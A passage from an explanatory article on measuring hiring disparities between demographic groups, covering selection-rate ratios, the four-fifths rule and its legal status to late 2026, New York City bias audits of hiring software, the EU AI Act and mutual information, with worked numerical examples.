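# Measuring whether hiring outcomes differ by demographic group: selection-rate ratios, mutual information and divergence

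## Hiring outcomes, groups and what it means for them to be independent

Measures of hiring disparity quantify how much hiring results differ between demographic groups, such as women and men, racial groups or age bands. Regulators use them to decide which employers to examine more closely, and researchers use them to compare hiring processes or screening software. The simplest measure compares the share of female applicants an employer hires with the share of male applicants it hires. Other measures, drawn from information theory or from sociologists' work on which jobs men and women hold, also account for the job each new hire gets.

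An employer may select groups at different rates, and the people it selects from each group may end up in different jobs. Either gap can be very large when the other is zero, so it matters which one a given number measures.

### Stages, and who counts as an applicant

Hiring is a chain of decisions. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) divides it into sourcing (advertising a job and searching for candidates), screening (cutting a large pool down to a manageable one), selection (interviews, offers and placement in a team) and the later evaluation of the people hired. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) uses records from eight US technology firms, covering about 799,000 applicants for 3,608 postings. The average posting drew 233 applicants, of whom about 36 (15%) passed the first screening, 7 passed the first interview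 and 2 (less than 1%) received offers.

A group's selection rate at a given stage is the share of its applicants who pass that stage. The rate for the whole process is the product of the stage rates, provided each stage's rate counts only the people who reached that stage, so small gaps at each stage can compound into a large one overall. If women pass each of three stages at 90% of the men's rate, they receive offers at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the men's rate.

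Gaps can also point in opposite directions at different stages. Parasurama and Ipeirotis simulated a policy of shortlisting equal numbers of men and women for jobs where women were a minority of applicants. On average, women made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of finalists. Calculated from these averages, shortlisted women would have passed the interview at about 69% of the men's rate, which is a gap against women. Over the whole path from application to finalist, however, women would have advanced at roughly one and a half times the men's rate, which is a gap against men.

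The definition of an applicant, which sets the denominator of the selection rate, needs as much care as the choice of stage. The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), the US Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors, worked with two definitions. Under the broad one, from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, an applicant is anyone who has indicated an interest in being considered and has not withdrawn. Under the narrower "Internet Applicant" definition, the person also had to show the basic qualifications for the job, and the contractor had to have considered them for a particular position. OFCCP gives the example of a hospital searching a database of 50,000 job seekers for a bilingual emergency-room nursing supervisor. Three basic qualifications cut the pool to 10,000, a fourth to 1,000 and a fifth to 75, and only those 75 could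 count as applicants. If the hospital then hires one person, the selection rate is 1 in 75, against 1 in 50,000 for the whole database. The rate for those 75 doesn't reflect any change the five filters made to the mix of men and women, because the filters were applied before applicants were counted. OFCCP tried to detect such changes by comparing the applicant pool with labor force statistics.

OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) removed the rules that contained the narrower definition, effective October 26, 2026, but left the Uniform Guidelines in place at other agencies.

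In the extreme case, the data contain no candidates from a group. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, a city employment service whose analysts search a commercial platform for candidates and send shortlists to employers. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's active labor force but were absent from the records. Their selection rate is zero divided by zero, so a selection-rate ratio is undefined for them. They may have been excluded, or someone may have truncated the data set by age.

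Datasets also differ in what they count. The Barcelona data hold about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, so one person can appear many times. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people, all processed by the software of one vendor, pymetrics. Its data record whether the software gave a "recommend" or "do not recommend". Employers made their hiring decisions afterwards, so a gap between groups in these data is a gap in recommendations.

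### The table of groups and outcomes

Once the groups, the outcomes and the unit of counting are settled, the data fit in a table with one row per group and one column per outcome. Take an invented employer to whom 200 men and 200 women apply:

| | Engineer | Sales | Clerk | Not hired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30 | 15 | 5 | 150 | 200 |
| Women | 5 | 15 | 30 | 150 | 200 |
| All | 35 | 30 | 35 | 300 | 400 |

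The employer hires 50 of the 200 men and 50 of the 200 women, so the selection rate is 25% for both groups. But it hires 30 men and 5 women as engineers, and 5 men and 30 women as clerks.

Raw counts are awkward to compare when groups differ in size, so most measures start from conditional shares. Dividing each count in a row by the row total gives a group's job distribution, which here includes "not hired". Of the men, 15% became engineers, 7.5% went into sales, 2.5% became clerks and 75% were not hired. For the women, the figures are 2.5%, 7.5%, 15% and 75%. Leaving out the rejections gives 60%, 30% and 10% for the 50 men hired, and 10%, 30% and 60% for the 50 women hired. Dividing each count in a column by the column total gives the make-up of an outcome. For example, 30 of the 35 engineers, or 86%, are men.

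Sometimes only the second direction can be measured. An outside auditor of job advertising can often learn who saw an advertisement but not who was using the platform at the time. Fabris and colleagues point out that the auditor can then estimate women's share of the audience but not a selection rate.

The best-known American table of this type has the same limitation. Since 1966, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal laws against job discrimination, has required larger employers to file a form called the EEO-1, with counts of their workers by sex and race in ten broad job categories. The form leaves out rejected applicants, so it can help show whether groups hold different jobs but is of little use for measuring selection rates. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reported that the commission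 voted 2–1 in July 2026 for a proposal to end the requirement.

### Independence

Group and outcome are independent when every group has the same distribution of outcomes, so that P(outcome | group) = P(outcome) for every group and every outcome. For example, if sex and outcome are independent, knowing an applicant's sex doesn't help predict their outcome, or vice versa. Writers on algorithmic fairness call this condition demographic parity.

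It is easy to work out what a table would look like under independence. Each cell should hold its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total. For male engineers that is 200 × 35 / 400 = 17.5, and the same for female engineers. The actual counts, 30 and 5, lie 12.5 away on either side. The sales and "not hired" columns match their expected values exactly. (Nobody hires half an engineer, so a real table will rarely satisfy independence to the last digit, even when the process behind it does.)

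Whether independence holds depends on how finely the columns divide the outcomes. Merging the three jobs into one column, "hired", gives 50 and 150 in both rows of the invented employer's table, so independence holds exactly, even though it fails badly when each job has its own column. Merging columns can hide a dependence but cannot create one, because groups with equal shares in every separate column also have equal shares in any sum of columns.

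When hiring outcomes are independent of group, the measures of disparity all take the value that means no disparity. The difference between two selection rates is 0, their ratio is 1, and measures that compare whole job distributions are 0. However, a zero difference in hiring rates guarantees independence only for the two-column table of hired and not hired.

Independence requires each group's share of hires to roughly match its share of applicants, not the groups to be hired in equal numbers. If 80% of the applicants are women, about 80% of the engineers hired must be women too. Parasurama and Ipeirotis contrast independence with the equal-shortlist policy, which they call equal selection. If 69 men and 31 women apply for 20 places on a shortlist, women get about 6 places under independence and 10 under equal selection, where the selection rate is 32% for women and 14% for men.

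### Entropy, or uncertainty in bits

Several of the measures express a departure from independence as an amount of information, and for that they need a unit of uncertainty. Entropy, written *h*, supplies it. An event with probability *p* carries a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits: 1 bit if it happens half the time, 2 bits if it happens a quarter of the time, nothing if it is certain. Entropy is the average surprise over all the possible outcomes:

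*h* = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*)

A fair coin has an entropy of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit. If a bent coin lands heads three times in four, heads carries 0.415 bits of surprise and tails carries 2, so the average is ¾ × 0.415 + ¼ × 2, or about 0.81 bits. The entropy falls to about 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and to zero for a coin with two heads, because the outcome is certain.

Half of the invented employer's applicants are men and half are women, so the sex of a randomly chosen applicant has an entropy of 1 bit before the outcome is known. Six in seven engineers are men, which gives an entropy of 0.59 bits, so learning that the applicant was hired as an engineer removes about 0.41 bits of uncertainty. Learning that the applicant was hired as a clerk removes the same amount. Learning that the applicant was hired for sales or rejected removes none, because men and women are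 equally common in each of those outcomes. The mutual information between group and outcome is the average of these reductions over all 400 applicants.

Comparing the entropy of the men's jobs with the entropy of the women's jobs does not reveal the difference between the groups here. The men hired split 60/30/10 over the three jobs and the women 10/30/60, but both splits have an entropy of 1.30 bits, because entropy depends on how evenly people are spread over the categories and not on which category is which.

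### Different jobs, worse jobs and unfair treatment

The same insensitivity to labels makes it useful to distinguish segregation from stratification. Groups are segregated if they hold different jobs, and stratified if those jobs also differ in rank, pay or desirability. (Fabris and colleagues draw a similar line between "horizontal" segregation, across industry sectors, and "vertical" segregation, in who rises to leadership.) Swapping the headings "Engineer" and "Clerk" in the table would leave the invented employer exactly as segregated as before, but would move the advantage from one sex to the other. Showing that there is an advantage at all requires a fact from outside the table, such as that engineers earn more.

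The Barcelona records provide a real example of women and men being hired in similar proportions but matched to jobs with different pay. Galdón-Clavell found that women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant, though the agency does not systematically collect data on what happens after it hands over a shortlist. The vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary €1,147 lower than those matched to men. This gap persisted within 15 of 20 sectors, so a table with one column per sector would miss the part of the stratification that occurs within sectors.

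Discrimination is a different claim because it concerns causes. Fabris and colleagues define direct discrimination as unequal outcomes that a protected attribute, such as sex or race, explicitly causes. They note that it is hard to prove because the investigator has to vary that attribute while keeping everything else as constant as possible. Some field experiments come close by sending employers applications that are identical except for signs of the applicant's race, but a table of outcomes doesn't hold other differences between applicants constant.

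Two different histories of the invented employer could produce the same table. In one, the 400 applicants have the same qualifications and preferences and apply to a common pool, and the managers steer men towards engineering and women towards clerical work. In the other, people apply for specific jobs, with 120 men and 20 women applying for engineering, 60 men and 60 women for sales, and 20 men and 120 women for clerical work. The employer hires a quarter of the men and a quarter of the women who apply for each. That produces the same table as the first history, with 30 men and 5 women in engineering, 15 men and 15 women in sales, and 5 men and 30 women in clerical work. Every measure computed from the table is therefore identical in the two histories.

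Equal selection rates don't prove that a hiring process is unbiased either. Parasurama and Ipeirotis write that demographic parity ensures that the hiring process introduces no bias, which seems too strong. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply, that 60 of the women and 40 of the men are qualified, and that the employer hires 25 qualified people from each group. Both groups have a selection rate of 25%, but a qualified man had a 63% chance of being hired, compared with 42% for a qualified woman.

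Galdón-Clavell is mostly careful on this point. The Barcelona data contain nothing on skills or work experience, and the audit presents the gaps it finds as differences in outcome that might stem from the candidate pool, the platform or the analysts. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain women's lower shortlisting rate for full-time jobs, because analysts choose the matches. That rules out preferences, but differences in experience between the men and women in the pool could still explain the lower rate.

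American employment practice attaches consequences to a gap in selection rates, whatever the employer intended. A substantially lower rate for a group is called adverse impact, and the Uniform Guidelines offer the four-fifths rule as a rough test for it. The Justice Department has issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on adverse-impact liability are unconstitutional, objecting that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes without regard to their likely intent. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule for November 2026 rescinding its interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, but that no such rule had yet appeared.

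## Selection-rate gaps and the four-fifths rule

A regulator has to choose how to measure the gap between two groups' selection rates before judging whether one rate is substantially lower. For example, suppose two screening tools each process 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. Tool A selects 60% of the first group and 45% of the second. Tool B, which screens for a more competitive job, selects 10% and 7%. Which tool has the larger gap depends on the measure.

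### Differences, ratios and odds

The rate difference is the higher selection rate minus the lower one, which is 15 percentage points for tool A and 3 for tool B. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, which is 45/60 = 0.75 for tool A and 7/10 = 0.70 for tool B. A smaller ratio means a larger gap, so tool B has a slightly larger gap by the ratio, although tool A's rate difference is five times as large.

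The odds ratio compares groups' odds of selection, where a group's odds are its selection rate divided by its rejection rate. Tool A's selection rates of 60% and 45% give odds of 60/40, or 1.5, and 45/55, or about 0.82. Dividing the higher odds by the lower gives an odds ratio of 1.83. Tool B's odds are 10/90 and 7/93, so its odds ratio is 1.48. An odds ratio of 1 means no gap, and larger values mean larger gaps, so tool A is worse by this measure as well.

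| | Tool A | Tool B | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 60% and 45% | 10% and 7% | |
| Rate difference | 15 points | 3 points | A |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.70 | B |
| Odds ratio | 1.83 | 1.48 | A |
| Rejection rates | 40% and 55% | 90% and 93% | |
| Ratio of rejection rates | 1.38 | 1.03 | A |

The difference and the ratio rank the tools differently because they measure different things. The difference measures how many applicants are affected. If the second group passed at the first group's rate, tool A would select 150 more of its 1,000 members and tool B would select 30 more. The ratio reflects the make-up of the people selected. When the groups are the same size, tool A's impact ratio of 0.75 means that the second group makes up 43% of those selected, and tool B's ratio of 0.70 means 41%. Suppose each tool has to fill 850 places, with half of the applicants coming from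 each group. Tool A would need about 1,620 applicants and would select 364 people from the second group, while tool B would need 10,000 applicants and would select 350. Tool B is therefore slightly worse for the second group per place filled, but tool A is much worse per applicant.

The impact ratio also changes if one counts rejections instead of selections. Tool A rejects the second group 1.38 times as often as the first, while tool B rejects it only 1.03 times as often. Tool B therefore shows almost no gap in rejections, even though the second group's chance of being selected is 30% lower. The convention is to count selections, which seems sensible when few people are selected and selection is valuable. It is less sensible for a background check that removes a handful of people from a large pool.

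The difference and the odds ratio show the same size of gap whether they are calculated from selections or rejections. Switching between the two only reverses the sign of the difference and inverts the odds ratio. For tool A, the odds ratio is 60/45 × 55/40 = 1.83, the product of the selection-rate ratio and the rejection-rate ratio. People misread the odds ratio as a comparison of selection rates, but members of the first group are 1.33 times as likely to be selected, not 1.83 times. The two figures are close only when selection is rare, as with tool B, where the odds ratio is 1.48 and the selection-rate ratio is 1.43. If an employer publishes the number of applicants and the number selected in each group, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

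### The rule in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines

American regulators chose the impact ratio as a way to decide which selection procedures to examine more closely. In August 1978 the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission, the Labor Department and the Justice Department adopted the Uniform Guidelines, which replaced two competing sets of federal guidelines. The agencies were concerned about written tests. In the notice that introduced the rules, the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (1978), they recalled that such tests had often kept minorities out of jobs without evidence that the scores were related to success at work. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court had held that an employer could not require a test or a high school education that screened out more Black applicants unless the requirement was related to the job.

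Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. They generally do not regard a rate above that threshold as such evidence.

The agencies explained the calculation in the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979). The employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and checks whether any result is below 0.80. In their example, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants (an impact ratio of 0.85), 48% of Hispanic applicants (0.80) and 45% of American Indian applicants (0.75). Only the ratio for American Indian applicants indicates adverse impact, because the ratio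 for Hispanic applicants is exactly 0.80, not below it.

Employers compare groups within one characteristic at a time, such as men with women or racial and ethnic groups with each other. The agencies did not require them to compare combined groups, such as Black women with white men. They also did not require the yearly calculation for groups that make up less than 2% of the labor force or of the applicants. The Guidelines do not cover age or disability, but they do cover every procedure an employer uses to make an employment decision, including interviews, application forms and physical requirements. In later guidance on hiring software, the EEOC explained how employers might monitor algorithmic tools under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that prohibits job discrimination.

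Employers make the calculation separately for each job. The invented employer of the previous section hired 30 men and 5 women as engineers. If all 200 men and 200 women had applied for those jobs, the selection rates would be 15% and 2.5%, and the impact ratio would be 0.17. If only 120 men and 20 women had applied, both rates would be 25% and the ratio would be 1. The four-fifths rule therefore depends on records of who applied for which job. If an employer lacks these records, the Guidelines let the agencies infer adverse impact when the employer also has fewer members of a group in the job than the relevant labor market would suggest.

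For each job, the agencies first look at the overall result of the selection process, from application to hiring, which they call the "bottom line". If the bottom line shows no adverse impact, they usually do not examine the separate stages. An employer could therefore keep a written test that screened out a disproportionate share of one group, as long as it hired enough of the group members who passed. The agencies made exceptions, such as for a requirement that courts had already found unrelated to the job, or for a procedure that helped keep workers in the jobs to which past discrimination had assigned them. They adopted the general policy because they had limited staff and many employers had worse results.

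Employees' representatives objected that equal opportunity belongs to individuals, so hiring some members of a group cannot make up for wrongly rejecting others. The agencies replied that they were only describing how they would use their own discretion, and that a rejected applicant could still go to court. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court also treated equal opportunity as an individual right. Connecticut had used a written test in choosing supervisors, which 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed, an impact ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white candidates, so the bottom line favored the Black candidates. The Court held that candidates could still challenge the test despite this result.

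### Why it is a rule of thumb

A ratio below four-fifths does not by itself establish adverse impact. The agencies' answers, also published as the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, describe an employer that selected 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women. The rates are 15% and 10%, and the ratio is 0.67, but four selections are too few to support a conclusion. In another example, an employer hired 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.75. If it had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black selection rate would have been 20% and the white rate 18.75%. The agencies considered it generally inappropriate to act on a gap that one different choice would reverse, but they would treat the gap as adverse impact if it persisted year after year.

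A ratio above four-fifths does not rule out a finding of adverse impact. If rejecting everyone with an arrest record would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of white people nationwide, the selection rates would be 90% and 96%, and the ratio would be 0.94. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the figures rest on a very large sample and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The agencies compared rejection rates instead in this case because the usual ratio made a gap they thought important look trivial.

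Under the formal provision behind both examples, smaller differences may count if they are both statistically and practically significant, while larger ones may not count if they are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant. Roughly, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The agencies did not make statistical significance the main test because even a large real difference often fails to reach it when an employer selects few people. They reserved such tests mostly for employers that make many selections.

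Recruitment can distort the ratio too. An employer that campaigns hard for female applicants may attract many who would not otherwise have applied, and may then hire a smaller share of them. The agencies said they would allow for that. An employer with a reputation for rejecting women may deter all but a few exceptionally strong female applicants, which will make its ratio look good.

Even a well-supported finding of adverse impact is not a finding of discrimination. The employer can keep the procedure if it can justify it, usually with a validation study, which tests whether the procedure predicts or represents job performance. A typing test for typists might have an impact ratio of 0.6 and still be lawful. The EEOC and the other agencies said that the rule only supplies a numerical basis for drawing an initial inference and requesting more information, and does not mean that the government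 would tolerate up to 20% discrimination.

### Criticisms of the rule

There is no mathematical reason to treat 0.8 as the point at which a gap becomes serious, and a fixed ratio permits very different gaps at different selection rates. If the most selected group passes at 60%, another group can trail it by 12 percentage points without falling below the threshold, but the limit is only 2 points if the most selected group passes at 10%. If every group passes at more than 80%, no ratio can fall below 0.8. The arrest-record example shows that the agencies foresaw this problem, but allowing for it makes the rule much less simple. They never set a number for practical significance, so an employer cannot tell in advance how large a gap will be acceptable when the ratio is above 0.8.

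A second difficulty is that the rule does not account for random variation, so it produces false alarms among small employers and can miss real but modest gaps at large ones. In *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, Cascio and Aguinis (2001) list the relation between the four-fifths rule and significance testing among the issues to consider in any revision of the Guidelines. The agencies defend the rule on the grounds that a significance test would let most small employers escape scrutiny entirely. This is a fair argument for using the rule to decide where to begin an inquiry, but it does not make a ratio based on four hires reliable.

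Comparing every group with the most selected one makes the problem worse, because the most selected group may be a small one that happened to do well. Suppose an employer hires 200 of 500 white applicants (40%), 190 of 500 Black applicants (38%) and 16 of 30 Asian applicants (53%). The impact ratios are 0.75 for white applicants and 0.71 for Black applicants, so both large groups fall below four-fifths, although their rates are nearly the same. If the employer had hired two fewer Asian applicants, both ratios would have been above 0.8. The 2% exemption doesn't apply, because Asian applicants make up almost 3% of the pool.

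The agencies did not require comparisons of subgroups because they thought a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have one against a combination of the two. That may often be true, but separate comparisons by race and by sex cannot reveal the exceptions. Suppose 100 people from each of four subgroups apply, and the employer selects 50 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women. The selection rate is 55% for both men and white applicants, and 50% for both women and Black applicants, so both impact ratios are 0.91. But Black women's rate is 40%, compared with 60% for the most selected subgroups, which is a ratio of 0.67. The agencies said that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup could suggest discrimination, which left them room to act on such a case, but they did not ask employers to look for it.

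The most consequential objection is that the rule pushes employers to hire by race. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), argued that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer who could be liable for unequal selection rates alone will be tempted to adjust those rates. Disparate impact is the courts' term for what the Guidelines call adverse impact. The office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut had outperformed others on a promotion exam, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that the city had illegally discriminated against those who had done well, because it lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for using the results.

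Defenders can point out that the Guidelines never required proportional hiring, since an employer with a low impact ratio could validate its test and keep using it. The Office of Legal Counsel responds that validation is so burdensome that it is hardly an option. By its count, the Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a study that correlates test scores with job performance, 19 for a study showing that the test samples the work itself, and 25 for a study of an underlying trait such as leadership. The Office adds that employers often cannot know whether they need a validation study until they have analyzed their results by race.

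The bottom-line policy partly supports this objection, because an employer's easiest way to avoid scrutiny of a doubtful test could be to hire more people from the affected group who passed it. But the objection concerns the legal consequences of a low ratio and does not show that the ratio describes the gap inaccurately. Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that statistical disparities can be evidence of intentional discrimination.

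### Federal law as of December 2026

The four-fifths rule is part of the agencies' guidelines for enforcing Title VII, not part of the statute itself, so an agency cannot end employers' liability for adverse impact by withdrawing its guidelines. Congress wrote the disparate-impact procedure into Title VII in 1991. A person who sues must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

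However, the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the four-fifths rule. President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025 with the stated aim of ending the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* recounts that the EEOC then decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, denounced the enforcement plan that adopted this approach and warned of biases in the AI tools that employers increasingly use for employment decisions.

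In February 2026, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas requested the Justice Department's opinion on the commission's guidelines. The opinion, dated June 9, interpreted Title VII's disparate-impact provisions narrowly, as a way of detecting practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination, but did not declare the provisions void. Under this interpretation, aptitude tests, background checks and educational requirements are presumed to be related to the job, and an employer has to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The plaintiff must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an alternative would work equally well, taking its cost into account. The opinion does not address age discrimination, which a different statute governs.

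The requirement to identify a specific practice, for which the opinion relies on *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), limits what hiring statistics can prove. In that case, workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that nonwhite workers held most of the unskilled cannery jobs and white workers held most of the better jobs. The Supreme Court held that these figures alone did not establish a disparate-impact case, because the workers had to identify the employment practice responsible.

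Crowell & Moring note that the opinion does not have the force of law, so private employers can still be liable, but expect defendants to use its arguments in court. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reported that the administration's position raises the standard for suits the EEOC brings. Judges will have to decide whether the narrow reading is right. Accepting it would be a large change, since employers have until now had to show much more than a rational business purpose.

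The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, then issued an interim rule removing references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations. It accepted comments for 60 days after the rule took effect. Federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures. NT Lakis, a law firm, reported that the rule took effect on July 31, 2026, and that private employers did not yet need to change anything because the EEOC's own copy of the Guidelines remained valid.

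The EEOC plans to rescind that copy in two parts. In July, the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explained that the commission had listed the rescission of the interpretive provisions, which include the validation standards, as a final rule projected to take effect in January 2027. It had listed the rescission of the duty to keep records by race, sex and ethnicity as a proposal, which must go through public comment first. By October 20, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* had reported that the rescission was at the White House for review before publication. As of early December 2026, the rescission does not appear to be final.

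The record-keeping duty looks more secure in the short term. DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers, reported that the White House regulatory office had approved it on June 24 for another three years, to June 30, 2029. With that approval, the EEOC can keep requiring the records, but it can still abolish the requirement.

If the rescission goes through, employers may lose more than they gain. They would no longer have to follow the Guidelines' detailed standards, but they would also lose an officially recognized way to show that a test is justified, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring claims. The National Law Review describes it as an open question whether courts would still find the Guidelines' validation principles persuasive, and advises employers to keep their records. The four-fifths calculation would remain available to litigants and auditors, who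 already know how to use it, and some local law depends on it directly.

### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to publish impact ratios for some hiring software. An employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Civil penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

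New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set out the calculation in rules it adopted in April 2023. If a hiring tool selects who moves forward, the auditor calculates a selection rate for each category of people and divides it by the rate of the most selected category. The result is the impact ratio from the Uniform Guidelines, but the city did not adopt their four-fifths threshold. A tool with an impact ratio of 0.3 satisfies Local Law 144 as long as the employer publishes the figure, although publishing it may lead to a lawsuit under other laws.

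Many tools produce a score instead of a decision. The auditor of such a tool finds the median score of everyone in the sample and calculates each category's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above that median. The impact ratio is the category's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any category. The auditor doesn't need to know which scores employers treat as good enough, but the ratio is a poor measure for a tool that employers use to pick a few people from a large pool. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take an assessment, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, the selection rate is 5% for women and 15% for men, which gives a ratio of 0.33 that the audit summary would not include.

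The rules require more subgroup analysis than the Uniform Guidelines do. The auditor has to calculate impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women or Asian men. A New York audit would therefore have to report the ratio of 0.67 for Black women in the earlier example of four subgroups. Age and disability are again missing from the required calculations.

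More categories mean fewer people in each, so the auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must explain the exclusion and still give the category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate. Because the 2% limit is a share, it is an unreliable guide to whether a category has enough data. It lets the auditor exclude categories with fewer than 10 people in a sample of 500, and categories with fewer than 20,000 in a sample of 1 million. The summary must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

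An auditor can combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so a vendor can commission one audit for many customers. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. If there is not enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data but must explain where the data came from. Pooling produces larger samples, but the ratios an employer publishes may mostly reflect other companies' applicants and other jobs. Candidates cannot work out that employer's own selection rates from the summary. The Uniform Guidelines, by contrast, call for a separate calculation for each job.

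Few employers seem to have published audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer can decide privately that its software falls outside this definition. Outsiders then can't tell whether the employer has no covered tool or is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call null compliance. The published audits are therefore a poor basis for estimating how large the gaps in hiring software usually are, since employers with embarrassing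 ratios have the most reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to them.

Enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in the two years from July 2023. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors identified at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work well because a rejected candidate usually cannot know that an employer used a covered tool, let alone that it should have published an audit.

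### Hiring systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies hiring systems that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Suppliers must manage the systems' risks, examine the training and testing data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them, monitor how they operate, keep the logs for at least six months and inform workers and candidates. A supplier could use selection-rate differences, ratios or odds ratios to look for bias, but the Act sets no threshold for any of these measures and does not require employers to publish the results.

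These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in spring 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU both backed moving the date to December 2, 2027 for systems of this kind. Suppliers and employers should therefore have until then to comply.

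## Mutual information between group and outcome

Differences and ratios of selection rates don't account for which job each person gets. They therefore show no gap at the invented employer, which hired men and women at the same rate but mostly for different jobs. Mutual information, written *M*, is calculated from the whole table of groups and outcomes. It is the average reduction, in bits, in uncertainty about a person's group after learning that person's outcome.

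### Two calculations with the same answer

The direct calculation compares each cell of the table with its value under independence. Let *p*(*g*, *o*) be the share of people who belong to group *g* and have outcome *o*, and let *p*(*g*) and *p*(*o*) be the overall shares of the group and the outcome. Then

*M* = Σ *p*(*g*, *o*) log₂ [ *p*(*g*, *o*) / (*p*(*g*) *p*(*o*)) ]

Of the 100 people the employer hired, half are men and 35% are engineers, so 17.5% would be male engineers if gender and job were independent. The actual figure is 30%, so this cell contributes 0.30 × log₂(0.30/0.175), or 0.233 bits. Female engineers are 5% of the hires instead of 17.5%, which contributes −0.090 bits. A single cell can be negative, although the total cannot. The two engineer cells add up to 0.143 bits, the clerks contribute another 0.143, and the sales cells contribute nothing because they match independence.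 *M* is therefore 0.286 bits.

The second calculation starts with the entropy of a hire's sex, which is 1 bit before the job is known. Knowing the job reduces it to an average of 0.35 × 0.59 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.59 = 0.714 bits, where the terms are for engineers, sales and clerks in that order. The mutual information is the difference, 1 − 0.714 = 0.286 bits, the same as in the first calculation.

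The two calculations agree because *p*(*g*, *o*)/*p*(*o*) is simply the group's share of the people with that outcome, *p*(*g* | *o*). The fraction inside the logarithm therefore equals *p*(*g* | *o*)/*p*(*g*), and its logarithm is log₂(1/*p*(*g*)) − log₂(1/*p*(*g* | *o*)). The first term is the surprise of learning a person's group before the outcome is known, and the second is the surprise that remains afterwards. Averaging over everyone gives

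*M* = *h*(group) − *h*(group | outcome)

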